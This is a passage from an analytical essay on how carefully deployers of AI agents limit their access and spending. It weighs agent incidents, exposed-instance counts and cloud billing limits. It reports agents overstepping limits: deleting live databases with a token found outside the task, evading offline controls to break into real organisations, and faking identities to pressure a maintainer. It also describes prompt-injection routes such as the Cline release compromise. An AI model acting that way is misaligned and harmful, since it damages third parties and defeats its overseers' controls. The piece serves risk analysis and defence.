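Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wants more independent evidence on prompt injection. In tests Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison doubts that any such check could stop a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running the tests.

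Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but under the new default, the people with the most at stake have to remember to do that.

### Accidents at large organisations

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending failed for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to The Decoder's summary, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a senior employee called this and a second outage "small but entirely foreseeable". According to Gizmodo, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it was reportedly working with an engineer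 who had broader permissions.

A spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters, but Amazon rejects the claim that AI caused it. The company blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It also denies that a second event affected AWS. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* gives Amazon's position as being that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

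Which account is right hardly matters for premise 1, because on either one an organisation with a great deal to lose gave a role too much access, and no second person stopped the change. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so the accident did make it more careful. The outage stayed small, presumably in part because AWS keeps its regions separate. Being able to contain mistakes this way is a real advantage of large organisations, but it is a separate matter from how much freedom they give their agents.

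In a data leak at Meta, a person carried out the harmful steps. Knowles (2026) reports in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* that an internal agent answered a routine query with faulty guidance, which led an engineer to expose a large volume of company and user data to employees who should not have seen it. The incident, which Meta confirmed in March, set off a high-severity alert and lasted about two hours. Tighter limits on the agent might not have helped, because the engineer had the necessary access and trusted the agent's advice.

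Summer Yue, whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email, also worked at Meta. The agent was her own, so the accident is weak evidence about Meta's rules. But an employee who runs a personal agent at work can give it as much freedom with the employer's data as with their own.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, knew the risks of agents well. In July 2026 it set agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project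 and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents during the exercise. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on the 28th, when a general security alert showed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

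The test machines were isolated from the rest of AISI's systems, and no agent tried to break out, but strangers on the internet had no such protection. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on other people's vigilance. Theory predicts that deployers who worry mainly about their own losses will leave others less protected than themselves, and this happened at an organisation that exists to protect the public.

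The agents in this exercise were ordered to attack a target and ran without the usual safeguards, so the exercise is weak evidence about how an office assistant would behave. It is better evidence about how deployers behave. An expert organisation gave capable agents more freedom than it could supervise because the same arrangement had caused no problems before.

### AI laboratories

AI companies are the hardest group to reconcile with premise 1. They have the systems that train new models and the weights of existing ones, which are the files of numbers that make up a trained model and which a thief could copy and run. They also know as much as anyone about how agents fail. If high stakes reliably made deployers strict, these companies would be the strictest.

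Anthropic's staff are among the heaviest users of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times they stepped in during a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In July 2026, members of the Claude Code team told Willison that almost everyone at the company used auto mode.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of mistakes its agents have made. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Auto mode has since stopped more serious mistakes. In one long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of graphics chips. Another agent,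 assigned to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

Anthropic had therefore given agents enough access to do expensive damage, but it had also installed a check that OpenClaw lacks by default, and the check worked. Premise 1 seems more plausible if it refers to checks of any kind rather than only to human approval.

Anthropic also became stricter as it saw the danger grow. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its use of agents had outgrown its usual access controls and monitoring by April 2026. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. This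 is strong evidence that high stakes can bring caution, since few hobbyists would give up that much to protect their files. But agents had already spread through the company before it tightened its controls.

The security drive also missed the tests run by outside partners. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in an environment built by another company. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude models then broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one case they took passwords and reached several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

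Anthropic discovered the break-ins only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. It had called the incidents mostly operational failures in July, but it now thinks the models also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The operational failure still matters most for judging who is careful, because neither company had properly checked that the machines were offline.

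OpenAI had a more serious incident that summer. Agents in its security tests got around the controls meant to keep them offline, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

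One reason for the laboratories' behaviour may be that organisations with the most to lose from agents also have the most to gain from them. Anthropic found that people who used auto mode at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans submitted about 25% more code changes for review. A gain of that size might save a hobbyist an evening, but for a firm with a thousand engineers it is like hiring 250 more. In Shavell's terms, *H* is large for such a firm, but so is *x*, because carefully reviewing every agent means giving up a great deal of work. A firm with ample assets can therefore still decide that full supervision isn't worth the lost work.

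### How many exceptions there are

A few careless deployers with dangerous access can do more harm than many hobbyists, so the number of such deployers matters. Suppose that 100,000 people deploy agents permissively and that 99% of them have nothing dangerous within the agent's reach. The remaining 1% would still account for 1,000 dangerous deployments. The figure of 100,000 is not especially large, given that one Anthropic study of Claude Code sampled sessions from about 235,000 users.

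A stronger tendency would not necessarily help. In the invented example below, people with dangerous access are a tenth as likely as everyone else to be permissive.

| | Users | Share who are permissive | Permissive deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous access | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| No dangerous access | 198,000 | 50% | 99,000 |

In this example, high stakes make people much more careful, and only 1 in 100 of the 100,000 permissive deployers has dangerous access. That still leaves 1,000 who could do harm. For the number to fall to ten, only 1 in 10,000 could have dangerous access.

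If each of the 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident in a year, the expected number of accidents is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the expected number is ten. The 63% assumes that the accidents are independent, but they may not be, because a flaw in a popular program can reach many deployers at once, just as the malicious Cline update put OpenClaw on thousands of computers.

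If the number of users doubles and the percentages in the table stay the same, dangerous deployments will double from 1,000 to 2,000, even if nobody becomes more careless. To keep the total at 1,000, the share of people with dangerous access who are permissive would have to fall from 5% to 2.5%. Claude Code's user base doubled in a few weeks in early 2026, and its users tend to turn on auto-approve more often as they gain experience.

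The 1% is the most uncertain number in this calculation. It is too high if hobbyists and small startups have no access that could harm other people, and far too low if dangerous access includes a freelancer's laptop with the passwords to twenty clients' websites.

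## What accounts and data small deployers hold

Premise 2, that hobbyists and small startups hold little valuable access, is true of someone who runs an agent on a spare computer, using a new email address and an API key with ten dollars of prepaid credit. If the agent goes wrong or an attacker takes it over, its owner loses ten dollars and an afternoon setting it up again. The premise is weaker for people whom others have trusted with access, such as employees, startups that keep customers' records, and programmers who can publish software to thousands of other computers.

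### Hobbyists who isolate their agents

Isolating an agent requires separate accounts as well as a separate computer. In its security guide, OpenClaw advises companies that share an agent to give it a dedicated machine, with its own user account, browser profile and online accounts. It also warns them not to sign the agent in to personal Apple or Google accounts or a personal password manager.

A separate machine keeps the agent away from the tax returns on the family laptop. A separate browser profile keeps it out of websites where the owner is still logged in, which it could otherwise use without a password. Separate online accounts matter too, because an email account opens from any computer. If the owner of a new Mac Mini signs the agent in to their usual Google account, it can read the same ten years of email as on the laptop. With all of these precautions in place, the owner has little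 to lose, although the agent can still send messages to strangers.

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collects the security advice that OpenClaw users gave one another on Reddit between January and July 2026. Of 543 suggestions, 27% were about limiting what the agent can access and 17% about isolation. Another 10% concerned credentials, including advice to keep real ones out of experiments. One person recommended a GitHub token that only lets the agent propose changes to code. The advice is better evidence of what users know than of what they do, especially since it came from discussions about security.

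Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used an AI model to label 73,093 Reddit posts, written between January and April 2026, in which people described their own use of OpenClaw. Two people showed the caution that premise 1 predicts. One had put the agent on Lightsail, Amazon's service for renting small servers, "to avoid it having access to my files". Another, who was considering it for a business, was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools".

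But only about a tenth of the posts were mainly about what the agent could access and who controlled that access. Users wrote more often about what the agent could do on its own, and in those posts Ma and colleagues found people widening its access. One user was trying to get the agent a phone number and a debit card.

An agent can only help with the accounts it can open, as the parent with the school emails found. Owners therefore connect one account after another, until most of the isolation is gone even though the agent still runs on a separate computer.

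An agent can still be useful when its reach is limited. Among 585 posts that discussed the agent's reach and reported how well it did its work, 76% of the writers said their wish for privacy, security or something similar was satisfied. Ma and colleagues conclude that users got useful work done within limits they had set beforehand. People who write about such limits are presumably more careful than most, but their posts show that a hobbyist can benefit from an agent without giving it access to everything.

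### Employees who connect a personal agent to work

Someone who experiments with OpenClaw in the evening may work at a bank during the day. Most descriptions of the user base would count this person as a hobbyist, but the access that matters is what they have through their job at the bank.

The most widely repeated figure on this comes from the security company Token Security. In *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk*, Balilti (2026) reports that 22% of the company's customers had employees actively using the program. The finding dates from early 2026, just after the program was renamed Moltbot, and is based on less than a week of analysis. Balilti does not give the number of customers or explain the method. The researchers presumably looked for connections between work cloud accounts and outside services, as the company's product does.

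Token Security sells software that finds and restricts such agents, so it has an interest in the result. Its customers may also be unusual, because a company that pays to track AI agents probably has many programmers, who were the first to try OpenClaw. The headline, "One in Five Have it Installed", is therefore broader than the evidence.

The 22% also counts companies, so a firm with one user counts as much as a firm with a hundred. Suppose every customer had 1,000 employees, and each employee had the same independent chance *q* of using the program. Then

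1 − (1 − *q*)^1000 = 0.22,

which makes *q* about 0.00025, or one employee in 4,000. The figure is thus compatible with very few people using OpenClaw at work. That is only mildly reassuring, because a single employee with broad permissions can expose a whole company.

The figure also doesn't show what the employees had connected. Balilti imagines someone who links an agent on a personal computer to the company's Slack, its internal messaging service, and then asks the agent over WhatsApp for last quarter's revenue. The agent reads the confidential messages and sends a summary to the employee's phone, and the security department sees nothing unusual. The scenario is hypothetical and comes from a firm that sells the remedy, but every step uses an ordinary feature of the program.

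Independent evidence on unapproved AI tools in general makes the scenario plausible. American Banker's *OpenClaw AI creates shadow IT risks for banks* cites a survey that found nearly 60% of American employees used AI tools at work without approval, and three quarters of those shared potentially sensitive data with them. Many of these tools were presumably chatbots, which cannot act on what they read. The security company Bitsight has also detected OpenClaw in the finance industry.

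American Banker points out that banks already run software that raises an alarm when an unapproved program opens sensitive files. That software works on computers the bank manages. On an employee's own Mac Mini, the bank has to rely on controlling which outside programs may connect to its accounts, and many smaller employers have never reviewed which programs can connect to theirs.

### The PocketOS deletion

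PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. A coding agent deleted its live database on 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database.

The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so it needed an API token, a credential much like an API key, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task.

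PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses. The team did not know that it could also delete data. A single request took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up their cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had restored a backup that was three months old, so every later booking was missing. PocketOS's newest customers were still paying for the service but no longer had accounts. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

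The outcome was better than Crane expected. On 27 April the founder announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also writes that the customer was back "with all their data", and that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site. The damage was therefore limited to a few days of disruption and a lot of manual work.

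PocketOS could not have counted on this. Another customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, after losing a database in the same way on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent.

Crane was a fairly careful deployer. The project had written rules against destructive commands, and the company used what Crane considered the best model available. But the rules were no more binding than Summer Yue's instruction to confirm before acting. Crane also had a lot to lose, because PocketOS depends on its rental firms. The case therefore counts against premise 2 more than premise 1, since a small business held records that other small businesses could not work without.

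Crane complains that every Railway token carries full authority, while Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that the easiest way to create one produced the broadest kind. On either account, PocketOS did not know what its token allowed. People tend to judge a credential by the job they created it for, but the possible harm depends on everything it permits, so a hobbyist who believes that an agent can reach nothing important may be wrong.

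Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website. That single change protects thousands of small deployers who would not have set up this protection themselves. But if an agent had sent the rental firms' customer records to a stranger, Railway could not have undone the leak.

### The altered Cline release

The credential that a software publisher uses to release updates may have no value on its balance sheet, but anyone who has it can run code on every computer that installs the next version.

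In the Cline case, the attacker reportedly obtained a publishing credential through the company's own agent for sorting problem reports. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) largely confirms this. The agent could read the project's code but not change it, so it appeared to have little access. However, it could run commands, and it shared temporary storage with the automated process that built new releases. That process could use the publishing credentials. Anyone who took over the agent could plant files in the shared storage and wait for the release process to pick them up.

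The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026. Nobody dealt with the report until Khan published it on 9 February. The company then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. Staff deleted the wrong token for npm, a service that distributes software packages, and left the exposed one active. The page they used to check their work omitted the exposed token and listed no active ones.

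On 17 February an outsider used the token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It stayed available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Some of these may have gone to automated systems, so probably fewer people were affected.

The altered version added only OpenClaw, which Cline stresses is legitimate software. Cline also stresses that its extensions for code editors were unaffected and that nobody took user data. The harm was small because the outsider chose a nearly harmless payload, but they could have used the same token to deliver a program that copied passwords from every one of those computers.

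This counts against premise 2, because an agent with few formal permissions gave an outsider a way onto strangers' machines. A volunteer who maintains a popular package alone may hold the same kind of token, and has no colleagues to read a researcher's warning.

Teams can reduce this access fairly easily. Cline no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens. It now publishes releases only through an automated process that proves where each version was built, and it will not let any future agent that sorts problem reports run commands. If these rules had been in place in January, an attacker who took over the agent would have found no long-lived credential to steal.

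### Counting exposed machines

Individual cases cannot show how many small deployers hold dangerous access. Several groups have tried to count the OpenClaw machines that anyone on the internet can find, which is a related but different number.

An OpenClaw owner manages the agent from a web page called the control panel. This page should normally open only on the machine that runs the agent. If the owner makes it reachable from outside, a scanner can recognise it, mostly by the icon in its browser tab.

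Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports the best-known count, by the security ratings company SecurityScorecard, which found 40,214 running copies of OpenClaw at 28,663 internet addresses. The company judged that an attacker could take over 12,812 of the copies completely, and it linked 549 to earlier breaches. The link does not show that OpenClaw caused a breach, and because rented addresses pass from one customer to the next, some of the breaches may have involved a previous customer.

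Other published totals are much higher:

| When | Exposed instances | Open to takeover |
|---|---|---|
| SecurityScorecard's report, 9 February 2026 | 40,214 | 12,812 |
| Its live dashboard, within days | more than 135,000 | more than 50,000 |
| Other checks, late March 2026 | about 500,000 | more than 15,000 |

The second total comes from *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* and the third from *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents. Part of the growth is real. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* explains that repeated scans for a flaw usually find fewer machines each time as owners install the fix, but new OpenClaw users were arriving faster than existing ones installed it. The dashboard also refreshed every 15 minutes, so two journalists could quote different numbers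 on the same day.

Growth cannot explain why the number of vulnerable machines in the last column jumps and then falls. Owners may have updated their software, but the late-March checks probably also used a stricter test. The number of instances linked to earlier breaches rose from 549 to more than 53,000 within days, which suggests that the dashboard had started counting something different.

Reports also disagree on the vulnerable share. Infosecurity Magazine gives 63%, while SecurityScorecard gives 35.4% "at time of writing". Neither matches the published totals, since 12,812 is 32% of the instances and 45% of the addresses. The 35.4% is close to the dashboard's later figure of 37% (50,000 of 135,000). For 63% to be right, the 12,812 would have to come from a group of about 20,000 machines, perhaps those whose version the scanners could identify, but that is a guess that outsiders can't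 check without the company's raw data.

An independent critique, *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), accepts the method for finding the machines but questions what the numbers mean. A visible control panel may require a password, and newer versions will not start on a public connection without a password or token. The critique also lists human approval of commands as one of OpenClaw's default protections, but the program's current documentation contradicts this.

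According to the critique, 78% of the exposed machines still displayed one of the program's two earlier names. Fixes for the three serious flaws that SecurityScorecard listed came out on 29 January, OpenClaw got its present name the next day, and the report appeared on 9 February. Most of these owners were therefore less than two weeks behind on updates, a normal delay for hobbyists but long enough for an attacker to exploit the flaws.

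The access behind each panel matters most for premise 2, but a scan cannot detect it. An empty test server and one connected to a company's Slack display the same icon. Infosecurity Magazine lists information services as the most affected industry, but that may only be because hosting companies own the addresses.

According to the critique, Alibaba Cloud hosted 45% of the machines and DigitalOcean, another hosting company, hosted 24.5%. Rented servers do not usually contain personal files such as family photographs or tax returns, so many owners may have kept their agents away from such files, deliberately or not. But a rented server is also easier to reach from the internet than a laptop behind a home router, so moving an agent to a server to protect personal files can make the agent easier for a stranger to take over.

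Balilti reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of panels that required no password and gave immediate access to API keys, login tokens and complete conversation histories. These owners had connected real accounts. Hundreds of machines out of tens of thousands is a small fraction, but these few exceptions could still account for most of the possible harm.

### One flaw in thousands of machines

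Even if nearly all exposed machines hold little of value, they all run the same program. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories (reports of a weakness) between 31 January and 15 April 2026. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes an early flaw that let an attacker take control of an agent after its owner clicked a single link.

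Users share configurations as well as code. Alibaba Cloud and DigitalOcean published instructions for installing OpenClaw on their servers. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that exposed machines cluster at large hosting companies, which suggests that people are copying the same unsafe setups.

Having little worth stealing protects hobbyists only while attackers have to choose their targets one at a time. A shared flaw lets attackers use the same work against many machines. Suppose an attack takes $5,000 worth of work to prepare and a typical hobbyist's machine yields $10. Attacking one machine would lose money, but attacking the 12,812 machines that SecurityScorecard considered open to takeover would yield about $128,000.

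The attacker also doesn't need to know in advance which machines are valuable. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed AI assisted mass exploitation and credential harvesting* (2026) describes an operation that collected credentials for cloud, payment, database and other services from tens of thousands of configuration files. The operator then appears to have tested them and picked out the most useful. The operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw in their daily work, but the victims did not necessarily run agents themselves.

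If 1% of the 12,812 machines held entrusted access, an attacker who took everything would get about 128 useful sets of credentials, and at $100,000 of harm each, the total would be $12.8 million. The 1% and the $100,000 are invented, but The DFIR Report did observe the method of searching everything and sorting it afterwards. The other 99% would also be useful to an attacker, since each offers a computer, an internet connection and perhaps a key for running up someone else's bill. A SecurityScorecard executive thought it "pretty safe to say" that somebody would try to combine such machines into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that an attacker directs together.

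A shared flaw also makes accidents happen at the same time. If each of the 12,812 machines has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being taken over in a year, about 13 owners will be affected, at different times. If there is instead a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a single flaw causes all of them to be taken over, the yearly average is the same, but about 999 years in 1,000 will have no takeovers, and in the other all 12,812 owners will need help at once. Railway took about three days to recover one customer's database, even though the customer's founder had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

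Updating the program does not undo an earlier theft of credentials. OpenClaw fixed another group of flaws on 23 April 2026. An attacker could combine them to read sensitive information and keep control of a machine. ThaiCERT, a Thai cybersecurity agency, told users to install the update and also to consider replacing their passwords and keys, in case someone had already copied them. To follow that advice, a hobbyist has to remember every credential the agent has ever been able to read, and Cline missed one even though it knew exactly which credentials it was looking for.

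## Cloud accounts and API keys as power that can be rented

According to premise 3, an agent can do no more harm than its deployer's access allows. This is true for computing power but not very comforting, because a deployer can rent far more of it than they could ever buy, and an agent with the right API key can rent it itself.

### How a cloud account works

A cloud provider such as AWS rents computers by the hour or second. A customer signs up with an email address and a payment card, then creates an API key. Any program that has the key can use it to start a server, usually within minutes. The provider records usage and charges the card afterwards, typically at the end of the month or when the bill reaches a certain size. Companies that sell access to AI models work in much the same way, but they charge for the text a model reads and writes, and some require payment in advance.

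A cloud account that bills afterwards is effectively a loan. The provider limits how much computing an agent can use by setting quotas on things like the number of processors a customer can run at once, and by capping how much a customer can owe. The deployer's savings don't matter until the bill arrives, so a student with $300 in the bank may be able to start the same servers for an afternoon as a company with $300 million. In Shavell's terms, renting increases the possible harm, *H*, while the deployer's assets, *A*, stay the same.

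The provider loses money when a customer cannot pay, so it has its own reason to be careful. Unlike most people a careless deployer might harm, it chose to deal with that deployer and can set limits beforehand.

### The DN42 scan

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent's attempt to join DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026 the agent posted a request on the hobbyists' code-sharing site. Its user wanted an index of the network by the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire. The agent's instructions barred it from writing code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to register it. The hobbyists told it to read the guide.

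To build the index, the agent would have to run a port scan, contacting each machine to find out which services it offers. Lan Tian explains that DN42's members mostly tolerate scans if whoever runs one announces it, lets people opt out and keeps to a reasonable rate. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that this agent had full access to the deployer's AWS account and planned to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". It ordered five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with services to spread the work between them. It then resubmitted the order several times, and Amazon started duplicates of the whole setup. Other people estimated that one server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

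The agent ran for about a day before the deployer shut it down. Amazon charged the deployer's card $6,531.30, and the scan never took place.

The deployer had taken some precautions. The agent was not supposed to write code in repositories without permission, and its key had an expiry date. But neither precaution limited spending, and an agent with a key that expires in a week can still spend a great deal on the first day. Amazon's quota for the account allowed at least 240 virtual processors.

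Amazon later cut the bill to $1,894, InfoQ reports. If the deployer paid that, their loss was 29% of the original bill, and Amazon gave up the other $4,637.30. Amazon's real loss was presumably smaller, since its prices include a profit and some of the servers might otherwise have been idle. The volunteers lost time working out what the agent wanted and arguing about what to do with it. They eventually banned it and made a rule that only real people could take part. The deployer reportedly also asked them for donations towards the bill.

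The volunteers had increased the bill on purpose. They fed the agent false information and drove up its outgoing traffic, which Amazon charges for. They also tried tarpits, traps that keep an automated program busy with endless useless text. Lan Tian filed the post under "Fun". An unknown part of the $6,531.30 therefore came from the volunteers' pranks rather than the agent's judgement.

The case fits the argument that reckless users can do little damage, since the bill was painful but not enormous and the volunteers suffered little more than a nuisance. It doesn't fit on the question of who pays, because Amazon bore most of the original bill. The harm could also have been greater, as most of DN42's machines are small rented servers and traffic at 20 gigabits a second could have overwhelmed some of them. The volunteers' suspicion probably did more to prevent this than any shortage of money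 on the deployer's part.

According to the chat logs, this deployer concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", although a spending limit would have cost less. That weakens a common reason for finding hobbyists' accidents reassuring, which is the expectation that everyone will learn from them.

### What a stolen key can spend

InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and then was charged $14,000 in a single day. Attackers had taken access keys from one of its rented servers and used them to run Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models.

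The team had reused existing keys while experimenting with a chatbot. It meant to run the chatbot on Haiku, one of the cheaper Claude models, and expected to pay less than $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, where AWS had enabled every model by default since 2025. The owners judged the keys by the job they had in mind, as PocketOS did with its token for managing web addresses, but the thieves could use everything the keys allowed. Nobody had deployed an agent here, so the case is better evidence about what a key is worth than about how agents go wrong.

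Igor Zhdanko, a solutions architect whom InfoQ quotes, says thieves want these keys because they can immediately resell the use of the AI models. A thief with ordinary cloud credentials still has to turn them into money, for example by starting servers, mining cryptocurrency on them and avoiding detection for days. This is a further problem for premise 2, because a hobbyist with an empty bank account may still have a line of credit that a thief can sell.

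Thieves are looking for these keys and logins. *An analysis of how internet scanners are targeting AI infrastructure* lists the files that one scanner requested from exposed machines, including those where OpenClaw and several companies' coding agents store their settings and logins, and those that hold AWS keys. Bruneau (2026), in *Scanning for AI Models*, reports similar probes on a monitoring sensor starting on 10 March 2026. In mid-April they all seemed to come from one internet address, so they may have been one person's work rather than a widespread effort. Such logs record only attempts, so they don't show how many keys anyone obtained, but the OpenClaw control panels that exposed API keys suggest that some attempts succeed.

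Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who reported the agency's case, argues that existing controls could have prevented both incidents. A customer can issue a temporary key instead of a permanent one, allow access only to the model that a program uses, and block an account from starting the most expensive kinds of server. An agent that can start only small servers can do less damage. However, the customer has to know about these controls and set them up before anything goes wrong, and a three-person agency may have nobody responsible for doing so.

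### Limits that are on by default

Companies that sell access to AI models usually limit new customers automatically. According to *Billing*, Google's guide to paying for its Gemini models, a new paying customer can spend at most $250 a month and cannot change that limit. New customers also normally pay in advance, starting at $10, and all their keys stop working when the balance reaches zero. Google announced the spending limits in March 2026, seven months after a billing error charged developers for images they never generated (PPC Land, 2026). One developer reported a bill of more than $70,000.

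Google has enforced the ceiling in at least one case. In *Gemini API billing account is stuck on Paid Tier 1*, a customer asks Google for help because the company has paused a service that reached $250.

AWS and Google Cloud don't cap spending on servers by default. AWS announced a real spending limit in September 2026, but only a limited number of customers can use it so far, and they have to set it themselves. On 4 December, the consultancy Convective still told readers in *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* that they would have to build their own cap. Google Cloud's caps, described in *Manage spend cap budgets*, are also optional, and they cover four services, including two for AI models, but not ordinary servers.

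| Service | Spending limit by default | Limit a customer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini models | $250 a month at first | A lower cap for each project |
| OpenAI's models | $500 a month after buying $5 of credit | A hard monthly limit |
| Anthropic's models | A monthly cap that depends on the customer's tier | A limit of the customer's choice |
| AWS, free plan | Up to $200 of free credit | None needed |
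| AWS, paid plan | None | A monthly limit, where available |
| Google Cloud's ordinary servers | None | None |

The starting ceilings matter less than how quickly they rise. An OpenAI customer who has bought $5 of credit in total can use $500 a month. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the ceiling rises automatically to $5,000 once total purchases reach $100, and to $200,000 once they reach $500. If the upgrades take effect promptly, the $500 and $5,000 ceilings would never stop a runaway agent on an account that tops up its credit automatically, because the agent's own spending would raise each ceiling before the agent reached it. The customer's card might still be declined, or a bank might block the charges as suspicious.

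Google makes customers wait as well as pay. The Gemini spending ceiling rises to $2,000 only after a customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment. It rises again, to at least $20,000, after the customer has paid $1,000 and waited 30 days. A new customer's agent that goes wrong on the first day will therefore stop near $250, however fast it spends. Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* explains that Anthropic assigns tiers automatically and that no deposit or purchase moves a customer to a higher one.

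Prepaid credit can be the simplest cap on spending. Heaton (2026) recommends buying credit in advance, turning off automatic top-ups and giving each automated tool its own key with its own limit (*A billing alert is not a spending limit*). A hobbyist who does this with $10 fits the argument about reckless users almost perfectly. But Google recommends turning automatic top-ups on so that the service doesn't stop, and its Gemini keys have no spending limits of their own, so a customer who wants to limit one agent's spending has to put it in a separate project.

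Providers can also remove optional limits. Torii, which sells software for managing companies' subscriptions, reports that OpenAI withdrew its hard spending limits earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July.

### How much gets through before a limit acts

Even a hard limit can only act on spending that the provider has counted. If an agent spends *r* dollars an hour and the limit takes *L* hours to notice, the bill will exceed the limit by about

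*r* × *L*.

On AWS, billing data can be 24 hours old, so an alert may arrive after most of the damage is done. The DN42 agent spent about $272 an hour on average, and the agency's thieves about $583. With a 24-hour delay, all the spending in both cases would have happened before an alert arrived. With the ten-minute delay that Google gives for its Gemini project caps, the same rates would exceed the limit by only $45 and $97. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, likewise promises that the new caps on AI services will act within minutes. The customer still pays for any spending above the cap.

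Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A large financial company had an agent look for discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a damaged entry, and the tool it used to format the entry failed. The agent kept trying to correct the entry, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000 and disrupting live business transactions. At that rate, a spending cap with a ten-minute delay would let through more than $8,000.

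This was one company's accident, but the deployer was neither a hobbyist nor a startup. Its size may have made the loss bigger, since a provider would be unlikely to let a new customer owe $50,000. When spending limits rise with a customer's payment history, small deployers can't accidentally spend as much. This supports the argument about reckless users, although the provider's limits restrict them, not a lack of money.

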